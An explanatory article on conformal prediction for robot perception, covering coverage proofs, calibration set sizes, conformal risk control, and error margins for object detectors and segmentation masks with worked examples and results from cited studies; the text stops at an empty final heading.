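# Conformal prediction for robot perception and the loss of coverage under distribution shift

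## What conformal prediction does and what it assumes

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that adds an error margin to a predictive model's output. An engineer compares a trained model's outputs with the truth on a batch of labelled examples, then uses the errors to turn each later output into a set of answers. If the engineer chooses an error rate of 10%, the set contains the true answer at least 90% of the time. The method treats the model as a black box and assumes nothing about the shape of its error distribution. Roboticists apply it to perception networks, which find obstacles, label pixels or locate objects from camera images and laser scans. The method's only substantive assumption is that the labelled examples and the situations the robot meets later are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability distribution.

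Suppose a warehouse robot's camera network estimates that an obstacle is 2.0 m ahead. Whether the robot should brake depends on how wrong that estimate may be, since the true distance could be 1.95 m or 1.4 m. An engineer can find out by driving the robot around and comparing the network's estimates with measurements from a more accurate instrument. If the error stayed under 15 cm in 90% of cases, it seems reasonable to report "2.0 m, give or take 15 cm". Conformal prediction uses the same idea, but counts the errors carefully enough that a theorem extends the 90% from past obstacles to the next one.

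The last layer of many classifiers, the softmax, outputs one positive number per class, and the numbers sum to one, but training does not ensure that 0.9 for "pallet" means a 90% chance of a pallet. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) warn in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* that softmax outputs may be arbitrarily overfit. They use the outputs only as a rough guide to which answers are more plausible, and take the error rate from held-out data. Conformal prediction goes back to a 1998 paper by Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and Vladimir Vapnik, and Vovk, Gammerman and Glenn Shafer set out the theory in their 2005 book *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World*. The "full" version retrains the model for every candidate answer, which is impractical for a large vision network. In 2002, Harris Papadopoulos and colleagues introduced split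 conformal prediction, which needs less computation because it trains the model once and sets some data aside to calculate the error margin.

### The procedure

Split conformal prediction has four steps.

1. Hold out n labelled examples that the network never saw in training. These form the calibration set.
2. Give each example a nonconformity score, a number that says how badly the prediction disagrees with the truth. For the distance network, the obvious score is the absolute error in metres.
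3. Choose the miscoverage level α, the error rate the user allows. Sort the n scores and take the k-th smallest, where k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ and the brackets mean rounding up. This score is the threshold.
4. For each new input, output every answer whose score would be no higher than the threshold. These answers form the prediction set.

With n = 99 and α = 0.1, k is 100 × 0.9 = 90, so the threshold is the 90th smallest of the 99 errors. If that error is 0.15 m and the network next predicts 2.0 m, the prediction set contains every distance with a score of at most 0.15 m, which is the interval from 1.85 m to 2.15 m.

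The engineer is free to choose the score. Absolute error gives every prediction the same margin. A margin of 15 cm, for example, is probably too wide for an obstacle at 2 m and too narrow for one at 20 m. A common remedy is to have a second model estimate the typical error for each input, and to divide the absolute error by that estimate. The margin is then the threshold multiplied by the estimated error. With a threshold of 2.4 and estimated errors of 5 cm for the near obstacle and 50 cm for the far one, the margins are 12 cm and 1.2 m. For a classifier, the score can be one minus the softmax output of the true class. A threshold of 0.8 then admits every class with a softmax output of at least 0.2.

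Coverage holds for any of these score functions, and even for an uninformative one. If the scores were random noise, the prediction set would be a random sample of the possible labels, large enough to contain the right one at the promised rate. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that the guarantee always holds, but the score function mostly determines whether the sets are useful.

### Why the coverage holds

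The proof shows what the method assumes about the data. Let s₁, …, sₙ be the calibration scores and s* the score that the true answer for the new input would receive. The robot cannot compute s* because the true answer is unknown. But the prediction set contains the true answer exactly when s* is no higher than the threshold, so coverage depends on where s* ranks among the calibration scores.

Assume for the moment that no two scores are equal. Put all n+1 scores in one list. If every ordering of the examples is equally likely, then s* is as likely to be the smallest of the list as the second smallest, or the largest: each rank has probability 1/(n+1). And s* is at or below the k-th smallest calibration score exactly when its rank in the full list is k or lower. Therefore

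P(truth in the set) = k/(n+1) = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉/(n+1) ≥ 1−α.

In the worked example this is 90/100, exactly the target. The n+1 appears because the new example is ranked along with the calibration examples. With 100 calibration examples, taking the 90th smallest score would give a coverage of 90/101, or about 89.1%, so the formula picks the 91st.

The proof uses exchangeability only once, to claim that every ordering is equally likely. Random examples are exchangeable if shuffling them leaves their joint probability distribution unchanged. The proof needs this to hold for the n calibration examples together with the new one. It also needs the scoring rule to be fixed before it is applied to any of them, so that exchangeable examples yield exchangeable scores. This is why the calibration set must stay out of training. Training partly fits a network to its training images, so it makes smaller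 errors on them than on new ones, and a threshold computed from those errors would be too low.

Choosing a model with the calibration set breaks the same condition in a subtler way. In an exercise in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024) consider a user who keeps whichever of two trained models has the lower error on the calibration set, then calibrates it on that same set. The guarantee no longer applies, because the user chose the model using the calibration examples but not the new example. An engineer should compare detectors on a third batch of data.

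Exchangeability is a weaker condition than the usual statistical assumption that examples are independent draws from one distribution ("i.i.d."). Examples that are i.i.d. are always exchangeable, but exchangeable examples can be dependent. For example, when images are drawn at random without replacement from a fixed archive, each draw changes what remains, so the draws are dependent, yet every order is equally likely. A random split of any recorded dataset into calibration and test images therefore satisfies the condition by construction, however odd the dataset. Coverage near 90% on such a split is good evidence that the code is correct, but poor evidence about a robot that works in a building absent from the dataset or reads video frames in order, each much like the last. When exchangeability fails, the proof no longer applies, and coverage can fall below the target.

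The same argument bounds coverage from above. Without ties, coverage equals k/(n+1), and rounding up adds less than one unit to the numerator, so

1−α ≤ P(truth in the set) ≤ 1−α + 1/(n+1).

The lower bound still holds when scores tie, but the upper bound needs an extra term, the probability that the new score equals one of the calibration scores. Ties can occur in perception, for instance when a network reports distances in steps of 10 cm or when the error is a whole number of pixels. If every score is identical, the set always contains the true value and coverage is 100%. Adding a tiny random amount to each score removes the ties.

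The upper bound limits the coverage but does not limit the size of the set. An inaccurate distance network gets a wide margin, and the bound only means that the margin is no wider than the network's errors require.

### The smallest usable calibration set

The threshold is the k-th smallest of n scores, which exists only if k ≤ n, or equivalently α ≥ 1/(n+1). If n is too small to meet this condition, the method sets the threshold to infinity and returns every possible answer, such as every possible distance to an obstacle. Coverage still holds because this set always contains the true distance, but the set is uninformative.

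For α = 0.05, the minimum is 19 calibration examples. With n = 19, k is 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the threshold is the largest score in the calibration set. With n = 18, k is 19 × 0.95 = 18.05, rounded up to 19, but there are only 18 scores. The same calculation gives a minimum of 9 examples for α = 0.1, 99 for α = 0.01 and 999 for α = 0.001. The minimum therefore grows roughly in proportion to 1/α, and every example needs a true label, which for a robot often has to come from a survey instrument or a person drawing boxes. At the minimum size, the threshold is also set by the single example with the largest score, so one wrong label can determine it.

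### Coverage for one fixed calibration set

The theorem guarantees marginal coverage, a probability averaged over all inputs and all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected. In practice, the engineer collects one set and computes one threshold. If the 99 examples happen to contain unusually few large errors, the threshold will be too low, and coverage will stay below the target for as long as the robot uses that threshold.

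How bad this can be is known exactly when the examples are i.i.d. and the scores have no ties. For a fixed threshold, the long-run coverage is the fraction of all future scores that lie at or below it. Replace each score by the fraction of the population that scores no higher, and the scores become numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the network. The coverage is then the k-th smallest of n such numbers, and that quantity follows a known distribution:

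coverage for a fixed calibration set ~ Beta(n+1−h, h), with h = ⌊(n+1)α⌋.

Beta distributions are a standard family of bell-like curves between 0 and 1. For n = 99 and α = 0.1, h is 10 and the coverage follows Beta(90, 10), with a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of about 0.03. For n = 999, it follows Beta(900, 100), with the same mean and a standard deviation of about 0.01. The standard deviation is roughly proportional to 1/√n, so a calibration set ten times larger reduces it by a factor of about three. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest about 1,000 calibration examples as a rule of thumb, since coverage at a 90% target then usually falls between 88% and 92%.

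The theorem on marginal coverage fixes only the mean of this curve. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) points out that the lower tail shows how often a calibration set turns out badly. With 99 examples, about 46% of calibration sets give a coverage below 90%, and about 6% give one below 85%. That 6% chance is a serious risk for a robot that will run for years on one threshold, because its error rate would stay higher than the specification allows.

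To guard against low coverage, Angelopoulos and colleagues describe running the same procedure at a lower error rate, which they choose from the Beta distribution so that the real coverage reaches the target with high probability. In the example with 99 scores, taking the 95th smallest instead of the 90th gives at least 90% coverage for about 97% of calibration sets. The margin grows by the difference between the 95th and 90th scores, which depends on the network.

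This stronger guarantee also requires stronger assumptions. Exchangeability of the n+1 examples is enough for marginal coverage but not for the Beta law. Suppose we randomly draw 99 images for calibration from an archive of exactly 100. Only one image is left to test, so coverage given the calibration set is either 0% or 100%, depending on whether the threshold covers that image, even though coverage averages 90% over all possible draws.

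Experiments add another source of noise because they measure coverage on a limited number of test examples. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) shows that the measured coverage over m test examples follows an exact beta-binomial distribution, assuming only that calibration and test examples are exchangeable and the scores have no ties. For 99 calibration images and 100 test images at α = 0.1, the standard deviation is about 0.042, so a measured coverage of 86% is no sign that anything has gone wrong. With 999 calibration images and 1,000 test images, the standard deviation falls to about 0.013, and 86% would be about three standard deviations below the target.

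Conformal prediction does not guarantee equal coverage for every kind of input. A threshold that averages 90% coverage can cover nearly every obstacle by day and far fewer at night.

### Bounding an average loss instead of a miss

Coverage depends only on whether each answer is right or wrong, which suits a distance estimate but works poorly for other tasks. For example, a segmentation network gives each pixel a probability of belonging to an obstacle. Requiring the output to contain every obstacle pixel in 90% of images would force the network to mark most of the scene as obstacle. A more natural requirement is that the output miss no more than 10% of obstacle pixels on average.

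Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the method to such goals. The engineer picks a family of outputs with one adjustable setting λ, where a larger λ means a more cautious output. For segmentation, the output could contain every pixel with a probability of at least 1−λ. The engineer also picks a loss between 0 and 1 that never rises as λ grows, such as the fraction of true obstacle pixels missed. Let R(λ) be the average loss over the n calibration examples. Conformal risk control uses the smallest λ for which

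(n/(n+1)) · R(λ) + 1/(n+1) ≤ α,

and if no λ qualifies, it uses the most cautious one. The expected loss on a new exchangeable example is then at most α, provided that the most cautious setting itself keeps the loss within α on every example. (The theorem also asks for a technical form of continuity in λ.)

The term 1/(n+1) accounts for the new example, whose unknown loss is set to its maximum of 1. If the average loss over all n+1 examples is at most α with this value, it is also at most α with the real loss. Let λ′ be the smallest setting at which the real average is at most α. The chosen λ is at least as cautious as λ′, so its loss is no higher. λ′ depends only on the collection of n+1 examples, not on which one is new. By exchangeability, the new example is equally likely to be any of them, so its expected loss at λ′ equals their average loss, which is at most α.

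With 99 calibration images and α = 0.1, the rule requires the average calibration loss to be at most 0.0909, rather than 0.1. If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, up to 9 of the 99 images can be misses, and the rule returns the 90th smallest score, as split conformal prediction does. The minimum calibration sizes are also the same, because the term 1/(n+1) remains even when the calibration loss is zero, and it must not exceed α.

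Angelopoulos and colleagues tested the rule on images of gut polyps, using 1,000 calibration images and a 10% limit on the fraction of polyp pixels missed. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the loss on the remaining 781 images averaged 0.0987, with a standard deviation of 0.0114. The average was just under the limit, but individual splits often exceeded it, which a bound on an expectation permits. Splitting the data at random also made the images exchangeable by construction. The bound also averages over images, so a network could satisfy it by missing a tenth of each obstacle or by missing one obstacle in ten entirely, and these errors would have very different consequences for a robot.

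The guarantee requires that the loss never rise with λ. A loss that counts false alarms as well as missed pixels can rise as the output grows, and Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the expected loss can then come arbitrarily close to its maximum, whatever α the user chose. They restore the guarantee by replacing the loss at each λ with the worst loss at that setting or any more cautious one, but this can force a very cautious output if the original loss fluctuates widely. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) seeks to avoid this by splitting the proof into two parts. The first shows that a rule controls the risk if it is stable, roughly meaning that its choice of λ changes little when one example is added to or removed from the data. The second shows that a loss that never rises with λ is one way to secure that stability.

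## Error margins for object detectors

An object detector takes an image and returns a list of boxes, each with a class label such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Conformal prediction is harder to apply to a detector than to a classifier, which gives one answer per image. A box has four coordinates, and the margins must be right for all four at once. The right margin also depends on the object's class, since errors tend to be larger in pixels for trucks than for pedestrians, and the predicted label may be wrong. The number of objects is unknown, so an engineer must match predicted boxes to real objects before scoring anything. The detector may also miss some objects, leaving no box to put a margin around.

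Researchers took on these difficulties roughly in that order, and the early guarantees left out the objects that the detector missed.

### A margin for each side of the box

In *Object Detection With Probabilistic Guarantees*, a study of pedestrian detection, De Grancey, Adam and colleagues (2022) computed a separate nonconformity score for each of the four box coordinates. The method first pairs predicted boxes with true ones, usually using the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the best one-to-one pairing. A pair counts only if its boxes overlap enough, as measured by intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. For each pair, the score for a side is the number of pixels by which the true box extends beyond the predicted edge.

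A predicted box can fail on any of its four sides, so allowing each side an error rate of α could make the whole box fail more often than α. De Grancey and colleagues therefore use the Bonferroni correction, which sets each side's error rate at α/4. The chance that the true box sticks out on at least one side is then at most 4 × α/4 = α, however the four errors depend on each other.

Suppose a detector places a pedestrian between x = 200 and x = 240 and between y = 100 and y = 200, counting pixels from the top left corner of the image. The engineer wants 90% coverage and has 199 matched pedestrians for calibration. Dividing the 10% miscoverage equally among the four sides gives each side a level of 0.025, so k = ⌈200 × 0.975⌉ = 195, and each threshold is the fifth largest of that side's 199 scores. If the thresholds are 10 pixels on the left, 12 at the top, 9 on the right and 14 at the bottom,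 the enlarged box runs from x = 190 to x = 249 and from y = 88 to y = 214. Its area is 86% larger, at 59 × 126 pixels instead of 40 × 100. If the pedestrian's feet are at y = 216, the box counts as a miss, even if the other three sides are fine. Dividing the miscoverage this way also raises the smallest usable calibration set from 9 pedestrians to 39.

The Bonferroni correction makes the margins larger than necessary when the four errors tend to occur together, as they do when a detector misjudges the size of an object. *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control* (Andéol, Fel and colleagues, 2023) replaces the four scores with the largest of the four overhangs and calibrates it at the full α. In the example, the threshold becomes the 180th smallest of 199 scores. If that is 10 pixels, the enlarged box measures 60 × 120, about 3% less than before. The reduction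 is small here because every side now gets the same margin, including those where the detector is accurate. *(Smaller) bounding box prediction regions* (Cyusa Mukama, 2024) obtains smaller regions with a copula, a function that describes how several variables vary together.

All these variants guarantee, with a chosen probability, that the enlarged box contains the whole true box of an object the detector has found. An object without a matching box never enters the calibration set and never counts as an error. If a detector finds 80% of pedestrians and its margins cover 90% of those, the enlarged boxes enclose only 72% of all pedestrians. Requiring more overlap for a match removes the worst-placed boxes from calibration, which shrinks the margins but leaves more objects outside the guarantee. In operation, the robot has no true boxes to compare with, so it cannot tell which of its detections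 the guarantee applies to.

Andéol and colleagues tested these margins on railway signals, using 3,414 frames from 41 videos filmed from trains on French lines and three detectors trained on other data (YOLOv5m, DETR and DiffusionDet). At α = 0.1, the four-threshold margins covered 95% to 100% of the matched signals, and the single-score margins covered 92% to 99%. To compare box sizes, they measured the "stretch", the square root of the ratio of the enlarged area to the original area, which is roughly the factor by which the sides grow. The stretch averaged between 1.45 and 1.96 with four thresholds, and between 1.35 and 1.81 with one.

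YOLOv5m needed the smallest margins, although it was the weakest of the three detectors. Its average precision, a standard score that reflects both how many objects a detector finds and how many of its boxes are right, was 0.23, compared with 0.45 for DiffusionDet. Andéol and colleagues explain that YOLOv5m returned few boxes but placed them accurately. If a study calculates margins only from the signals a detector matched, the detector can get smaller margins by missing the hard ones.

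Missed objects are less of a concern when every image contains one large object. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) applies the four-threshold method to runways seen from landing aircraft. In the landing system it describes, a detector draws a box around the runway, and later stages crop the image to that box, locate the runway's corners and compute the aircraft's position. A box that cuts off part of the runway can therefore spoil the position estimate.

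With α = 0.3, the target was 70%, and the measured coverage was between 74% and 77%. The margins averaged 7 to 12 pixels per side, and the stretch was between 1.11 and 1.16. When Zouzou and colleagues counted a detection as correct only if its box contained the whole runway, the margins raised the detectors' average precision from about 1% to between 53% and 57%. But about a quarter of the enlarged boxes cut off part of the runway, which seems a lot for a landing aid. A lower α would reduce that fraction and widen the margins.

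### Allowing for a wrong class

A single set of thresholds for all classes pools the errors on people with those on buses. An engineer can instead calibrate each class separately, as one could for each kind of weather. In operation, however, the robot has only the predicted class, so if the detector misclassifies an object, the robot uses the margin for the wrong class.

*Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction* (Timans, Straehle and colleagues, 2024) solves this by calibrating the class first. The method computes a threshold for each class on one minus the detector's probability for that class. The classes that fall within their thresholds form a set that contains the true class at least 99% of the time. For each side of the box, the method then uses the widest margin among the classes in the set.

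Suppose the detector in the earlier example leaves both pedestrian and cyclist as possible labels for the person, and the cyclist margins are 16, 11, 18 and 13 pixels. The combined margins are 16, 12, 18 and 14 pixels, so the box grows to 74 × 126 pixels. Its area is 2.3 times the original, compared with 1.9 times when pedestrian is the only possible label.

The guarantee is that the class set contains the true class and the intervals for that class contain all four true coordinates. It holds separately for each class, but only for objects that the detector has found. Timans and colleagues set error rates of 1% for the class and 10% for the box, and put the joint probability at no less than 0.99 × 0.90 = 0.891. Multiplying the two probabilities requires the events to be independent, which they argue follows from running two distinct conformal procedures. But both procedures act on the same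 object, and a cyclist half hidden behind a van is harder both to classify and to locate, so the events may not be independent.

Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues raise this objection in *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026). They instead assume that the two successes have a non-negative correlation, which keeps the product a valid lower bound. The choice of assumption matters little in practice, because adding the two error rates, as in the Bonferroni correction, gives a joint probability of at least 1 − 0.01 − 0.10 = 0.89 with no assumption about dependence. Either assumption raises this bound by only 0.001.

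Timans and colleagues tested the method on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, and on two driving-image datasets, Cityscapes and BDD100k. It reached its targets for both labels and boxes on all three, and its label sets contained up to four classes on average. Using only the most likely class missed the true label too often, and using every class made the boxes needlessly wide.

The width of the intervals depends on the detector. For the box step alone, with fixed-width margins on COCO, the interval for each coordinate averaged 55 pixels with one detector (Faster R-CNN) and 42 with a better one (Sparse R-CNN). Coverage was 88% and 89%, just under the 90% target. For comparison, Timans and colleagues also tested a deep ensemble, which measures uncertainty by how much several trained networks disagree. Its intervals averaged 12 pixels, but they contained all four coordinates for only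 21% of objects.

Fixed-width margins also covered large objects far less often than small ones. Scaling the margins by the ensemble's disagreement made coverage more even across sizes but made the intervals somewhat wider on average. The guarantee is per class and does not extend to object size.

### Whole-box coverage on KITTI, BDD and CODA

To scale the margins with less computation, Ries and colleagues trained a detector, EfficientDet, to output an estimate of its own error along with each coordinate. This takes one pass through one network instead of an ensemble. They compared fixed and scaled margins on three driving datasets, using one detector trained on KITTI and another trained on BDD. They also ran the BDD detector on CODA, a collection of unusual road scenes.

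Their α applies separately to each of the box's four coordinates. With α = 0.1, the guarantee for a whole box is 1 − 4 × 0.1 = 60%, not 90%. The table gives their results over 100 random splits, with scaling by the detector's raw error estimates.

| Dataset | Guaranteed coverage | Measured, fixed margins | Measured, scaled margins | IoU, fixed | IoU, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 60% | 75% | 72% | 75.0% | 80.4% |
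| BDD | 60% | 74% | 72% | 43.2% | 46.2% |
| CODA | 60% | 72% | 70% | 44.8% | 50.6% |

Coverage exceeds the guarantee because the Bonferroni correction adds the four error rates as if no two errors fell on the same box. Even so, about one in four true boxes lay outside its fixed margins. The percentages are calculated only from the detector's predictions, so missed objects do not lower them.

Ries and colleagues conclude that scaling gives tighter boxes without sacrificing coverage. Coverage stays above the 60% guarantee but falls by two or three percentage points, which may account for part of the gain in IoU. Scaling probably still helps, because a score that penalizes both wide intervals and misses improved by 8% to 18%.

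Ries and colleagues present their CODA experiment as a test under distribution shift and say that it illustrates what happens when exchangeability fails, but the CODA thresholds seem to have been calibrated on CODA itself. Although they do not discuss CODA's calibration separately, they state that all experiments use random splits, with 80% of the data for calibration and 20% for evaluation. If so, the calibration and test data were exchangeable, and coverage should hold on CODA just as it does on BDD. The experiment would then test a detector that has been moved to unfamiliar scenes and recalibrated there, which is a much easier case than keeping the old thresholds. The shift affected the quality of the boxes instead. After enlargement, fewer of the badly placed boxes contained the whole object on CODA than on the other two datasets.

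Ries and colleagues also ran the two-step method on KITTI. With fixed margins, coverage rose from 75% to 77% but IoU fell from 75.0% to 68.5%. With scaled margins, coverage rose from 72% to 76% and IoU fell from 80.4% to 76.7%. They did not try the method on BDD or CODA, where they expected a less certain classifier to produce large class sets and very wide boxes. Their class step uses one threshold for all classes, so its 99% guarantee is an average over classes, which is weaker than the per-class guarantee of Timans and colleagues.

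### Counting the objects that the detector misses

A guarantee has to cover whole images to include missed objects. In the railway study, Andéol and colleagues treat an image with all its signals as one calibration example and apply conformal risk control. Their loss is the fraction of signals in the image that the enlarged boxes do not fully cover, so a missed signal counts as an error. Treating images as the examples also fits the exchangeability condition better, because signals in the same frame share light and camera position, and signals pooled from exchangeable images may therefore not be exchangeable.

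Two of the three original detectors could not meet the 10% risk limit at any margin. If a detector returns no box on an image that contains a signal, the loss is 1 however large the margin. With 1,914 calibration images, the risk-control rule requires a total loss of at most 0.1 × 1,915 − 1 = 190.5, so a detector with more than 190 such images cannot meet the limit.

Andéol and colleagues also trained YOLOv5m and DETR further on railway images, which made the goal reachable for both. The table compares the stretch when only matched signals count and when all signals count. The last column uses a more lenient loss, the fraction of each signal's area that the boxes miss.

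| Detector | Average precision | Matched signals only | All signals, whole box | All signals, area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5m, original | 0.23 | 1.35 | unreachable | unreachable |
| DETR, original | 0.29 | 1.81 | unreachable | unreachable |
| DiffusionDet, original | 0.45 | 1.53 | 3.22 | 1.56 |
| YOLOv5m, further trained | 0.36 | 1.33 | 13.06 | 12.25 |
| DETR, further trained | 0.42 | 1.61 | 3.36 | 2.16 |

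The further-trained YOLOv5m has the smallest boxes when only matched signals are counted and by far the largest when all signals are counted. Margins can cover a missed signal only by enlarging a box elsewhere in the image until it reaches that signal. A box with sides 13 times their original length may contain the signal but is of little use for locating it.

A better remedy is to let the detector return more boxes. Most detectors generate many candidates and discard those below a confidence cut-off, which Andéol and colleagues had earlier fixed at 0.3. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) introduces SeqCRC, a method that calibrates this cut-off as well, setting three parameters on the same calibration images.

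1. Lower the confidence cut-off until enough boxes remain. A strict version of the loss is 1 whenever an image has fewer boxes than objects. A milder version is the shortfall as a fraction of the objects, so three boxes for four pedestrians give a loss of 0.25.
2. With the cut-off in place, widen the margins until the average localization loss is low enough. This loss can be the fraction of objects that stick out of their boxes or the fraction of their area that does.
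3. Also with the cut-off in place, enlarge the class sets until they contain the true class of enough objects.

SeqCRC's first step only counts boxes and ignores where they are. The second step accounts for missed objects by pairing every true object with the nearest predicted box, however far away. Two objects may share a box, so a pedestrian without a box of their own is paired with someone else's, and the loss goes up unless the margin is large enough to reach the pedestrian.

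Using the same images for all three steps creates a problem for the proof. The margins depend on a cut-off computed from the calibration images but not the new one, so the proof cannot treat the calibration images and the new image as interchangeable. SeqCRC therefore computes two cut-offs. The robot uses one that assumes the worst possible loss on the new image, which keeps more boxes. The engineer calibrates the margins and class sets with another that assumes zero loss, which keeps fewer boxes. The cut-off one would choose if the new loss were known lies between the two, so the margins are at least as wide as they need to be and the robot keeps at least as many boxes as it needs.

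On a new image, the expected localization loss is guaranteed to be at most α_loc and the expected class loss at most α_cls. The expected value of the larger of the two losses is at most α_loc + α_cls. Suppose α_loc is 5% and the localization loss is the fraction of objects that aren't entirely inside their boxes. Then on average at most 5% of the objects in an image stick out of their boxes. This count includes objects that a fixed cut-off would have missed. The guarantee averages over all images, and an image without objects has a loss of zero. If half of all images are empty, the guarantee therefore allows an average loss of 10% on the images that contain objects.

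The proof makes three further assumptions. The images must be i.i.d., not just exchangeable. The detector must produce at least one candidate box for every image that contains an object. The losses must never rise when the cut-off admits more boxes, but they can, because a new box may become the "nearest" one to an object while fitting it worse. Andéol and colleagues use the same kind of worst-case replacement as in conformal risk control, which makes the boxes and class sets larger.

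Andéol and colleagues tested SeqCRC on 5,000 images from COCO's validation split, using half for calibration and half for testing. They acknowledge that using validation images could break the i.i.d. assumption, since developers may have used the same images to choose their models. With DETR and limits of 5% each for localization and class, the larger of the two losses averaged between 8.3% and 10.0%, within the combined limit of 10%.

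DETR returned an average of 19 boxes per image with the milder counting loss and 26 with the strict one. COCO images average between seven and eight labelled objects, so more than half of these boxes were duplicates or false alarms. SeqCRC limits only what the detector misses. Andéol and colleagues explain that the share of correct boxes can rise or fall as the cut-off moves, and that replacing this share with a bound that moves in only one direction generally fails because the bound is too loose. A false alarm may make a robot brake or detour to avoid an obstacle that does not exist.

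The sizes of the boxes and class sets depend heavily on how SeqCRC chooses the "nearest" box to each object. The lowest stretch was 1.06 with the area loss and 1.58 with the whole-object loss, and the smallest class sets averaged 1.04 classes, but no single pairing rule achieved both small boxes and small class sets. Pairing by position alone gave a stretch of 1.06 but class sets of 44 classes. Pairing by class probability alone gave class sets of 1.04 classes but a stretch of 15. A mixture of the two rules gave a stretch of 1.40 and about nine classes per box.

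The choice of detector involves a trade-off between the number of boxes and their size. With the combined limit relaxed to 20%, YOLOv8 returned 10 to 15 boxes per image with a stretch of 2.6 to 4.8, while DETR returned 14 to 24 with a stretch of 1.0 to 1.4. Either detector can meet the same guarantee, so the better choice depends on whether the robot handles many small obstacles or a few large ones more easily.

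Even a guarantee that includes missed objects depends on the accuracy of the labels. Andéol and colleagues found that COCO's annotators sometimes drew one box around a group of animals and left individual animals unlabelled. An unlabelled object cannot count as missed, so if annotators tend to overlook distant pedestrians, the calibrated detector can also fail to detect them without violating its guarantee.

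## Error margins for image segmentation and occupancy maps

A segmentation network labels every pixel of an image, for example as road, building or pedestrian. Its output can follow an object's outline more closely than a bounding box can, but it also contains far more labels that could be wrong, since one image from Cityscapes has about two million pixels.

Requiring the prediction set to contain the true class at every pixel makes it far too large, because an image's nonconformity score is then the score of its worst pixel. Most images have at least a few pixels where the network is confidently wrong, often at the edge of an object, so the threshold is close to its maximum. *Conformal Semantic Image Segmentation* (Mossina, Dalmau and Andéol, 2024) shows a Cityscapes example at α = 0.01 in which most pixels receive all 19 classes.

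Engineers therefore use weaker guarantees. They can use conformal risk control to bound the expected fraction of pixels whose true label is missing from the prediction set, or they can require the set to contain a chosen share of the true mask, possibly all of it, in at least a fraction 1−α of images.

### Several labels per pixel

Mossina and colleagues label each pixel with every class whose softmax output is at least 1−λ, and always include the top class. Suppose the outputs for a pixel near a kerb are 0.90 for road, 0.08 for pavement and 0.015 for car. With λ = 0.95, the pixel is labelled road and pavement, and with λ = 0.99, car is added. Conformal risk control sets λ to limit the fraction of pixels whose true class is left out.

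The tests used Cityscapes, ADE20K (general scenes with 150 classes) and LoveDA (aerial images with 7 classes). The table shows averages over ten random splits of the images into calibration and test sets.

| Dataset | Limit on missed pixels (α) | Measured | Labels per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 5% | 4.1% | 1.00 |
| Cityscapes | 1% | 0.6% | 1.23 |
| Cityscapes | 0.5% | 0.1% | 2.00 |
| ADE20K | 10% | 9.8% | 1.36 |
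| ADE20K | 5% | 4.8% | 2.47 |
| ADE20K | 1% | 0.8% | 15.29 |
| LoveDA | 10% | 10.0% | 2.65 |
| LoveDA | 5% | 4.9% | 4.07 |
| LoveDA | 1% | 0.8% | 6.35 |

The Cityscapes network mislabels only 4.1% of pixels, so it meets the 5% limit without any extra labels. On LoveDA, meeting the 1% limit means keeping more than six of the seven possible labels per pixel.

A limit on the error rate across all pixels also guarantees little about small objects. One per cent of a Cityscapes image is about 21,000 pixels, and a pedestrian 60 pixels wide and 160 high takes up fewer than 10,000. Mossina and colleagues suggest giving some classes more weight in the loss, or calibrating only on priority classes such as pedestrians.

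### A margin around the mask

Some segmentation systems output only a mask, without scores. *Conformal Prediction for Image Segmentation Using Morphological Prediction Sets* (Mossina and Friedrich, 2025) calibrates such systems by dilation, which grows a mask by a thin layer. With a cross-shaped template, each dilation adds every pixel directly above, below, left or right of the mask. The nonconformity score is the number of dilations needed before the mask contains at least a fraction τ of the true pixels.

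Suppose an engineer has three calibration images, each showing one obstacle, and wants to cover the whole obstacle (τ = 1). In the first image, the predicted mask already contains every true pixel, so the score is 0, however much background the mask contains. In the second, the obstacle extends one column further right than the prediction, so the score is 1. In the third, the obstacle has 100 pixels. One dilation covers 99 of them, but the last lies two columns to the right of the nearest predicted pixel and one row above it. Reaching it takes 2 + 1 = 3 dilations, so the score is 3.

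With three examples, the smallest usable α is 1/4. Then k = ⌈4 × 0.75⌉ = 3, and the threshold is the largest score, 3. A new 10 × 20 mask grows from 200 to 392 pixels, and the enlarged mask contains the whole obstacle with at least 75% probability. A single stray pixel determined this margin. With τ = 0.99, the third score would fall to 1, and the new mask would grow to only 260 pixels.

Mossina and Friedrich tested the method on medical images. They used the gut polyp images from Angelopoulos and colleagues' work on conformal risk control to compare dilation with lowering the network's score cut-off. The "area ratio" in the table is the enlarged area divided by the predicted area, without the square root that the railway study applied to boxes.

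| Target coverage | Share of mask (τ) | Measured coverage, dilation | Dilations | Area ratio, dilation | Area ratio, lower cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 90.9% | 6.1 | 1.25 | 1.22 |
| 90% | 99% | 89.8% | 17.5 | 1.78 | 8.95 |
| 90% | 99.9% | 90.4% | 22.5 | 2.03 | 15.00 |
| 95% | 99.9% | 96.2% | 69.2 | 4.84 | 16.06 |

At the stricter settings, dilation needed much smaller masks than lowering the score cut-off did, although dilation uses less information. Mossina and Friedrich attribute this to noise in the network's scores, which made the lower cut-off include pixels far from the polyp.

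Raising the target from 90% to 95% of images tripled the number of dilations, probably because in a small group of images the network missed a region far from its predicted mask. Dilation can reach such a region only by covering everything in between. If the predicted mask is empty, dilation cannot help, just as adding a margin to boxes cannot help when a detector returns no box.

The physical width of a margin set in pixels also grows with distance from the camera. In a robot's camera image, a 17-pixel margin covers ten times the width at 20 m that it does at 2 m.

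### Sets of candidate masks

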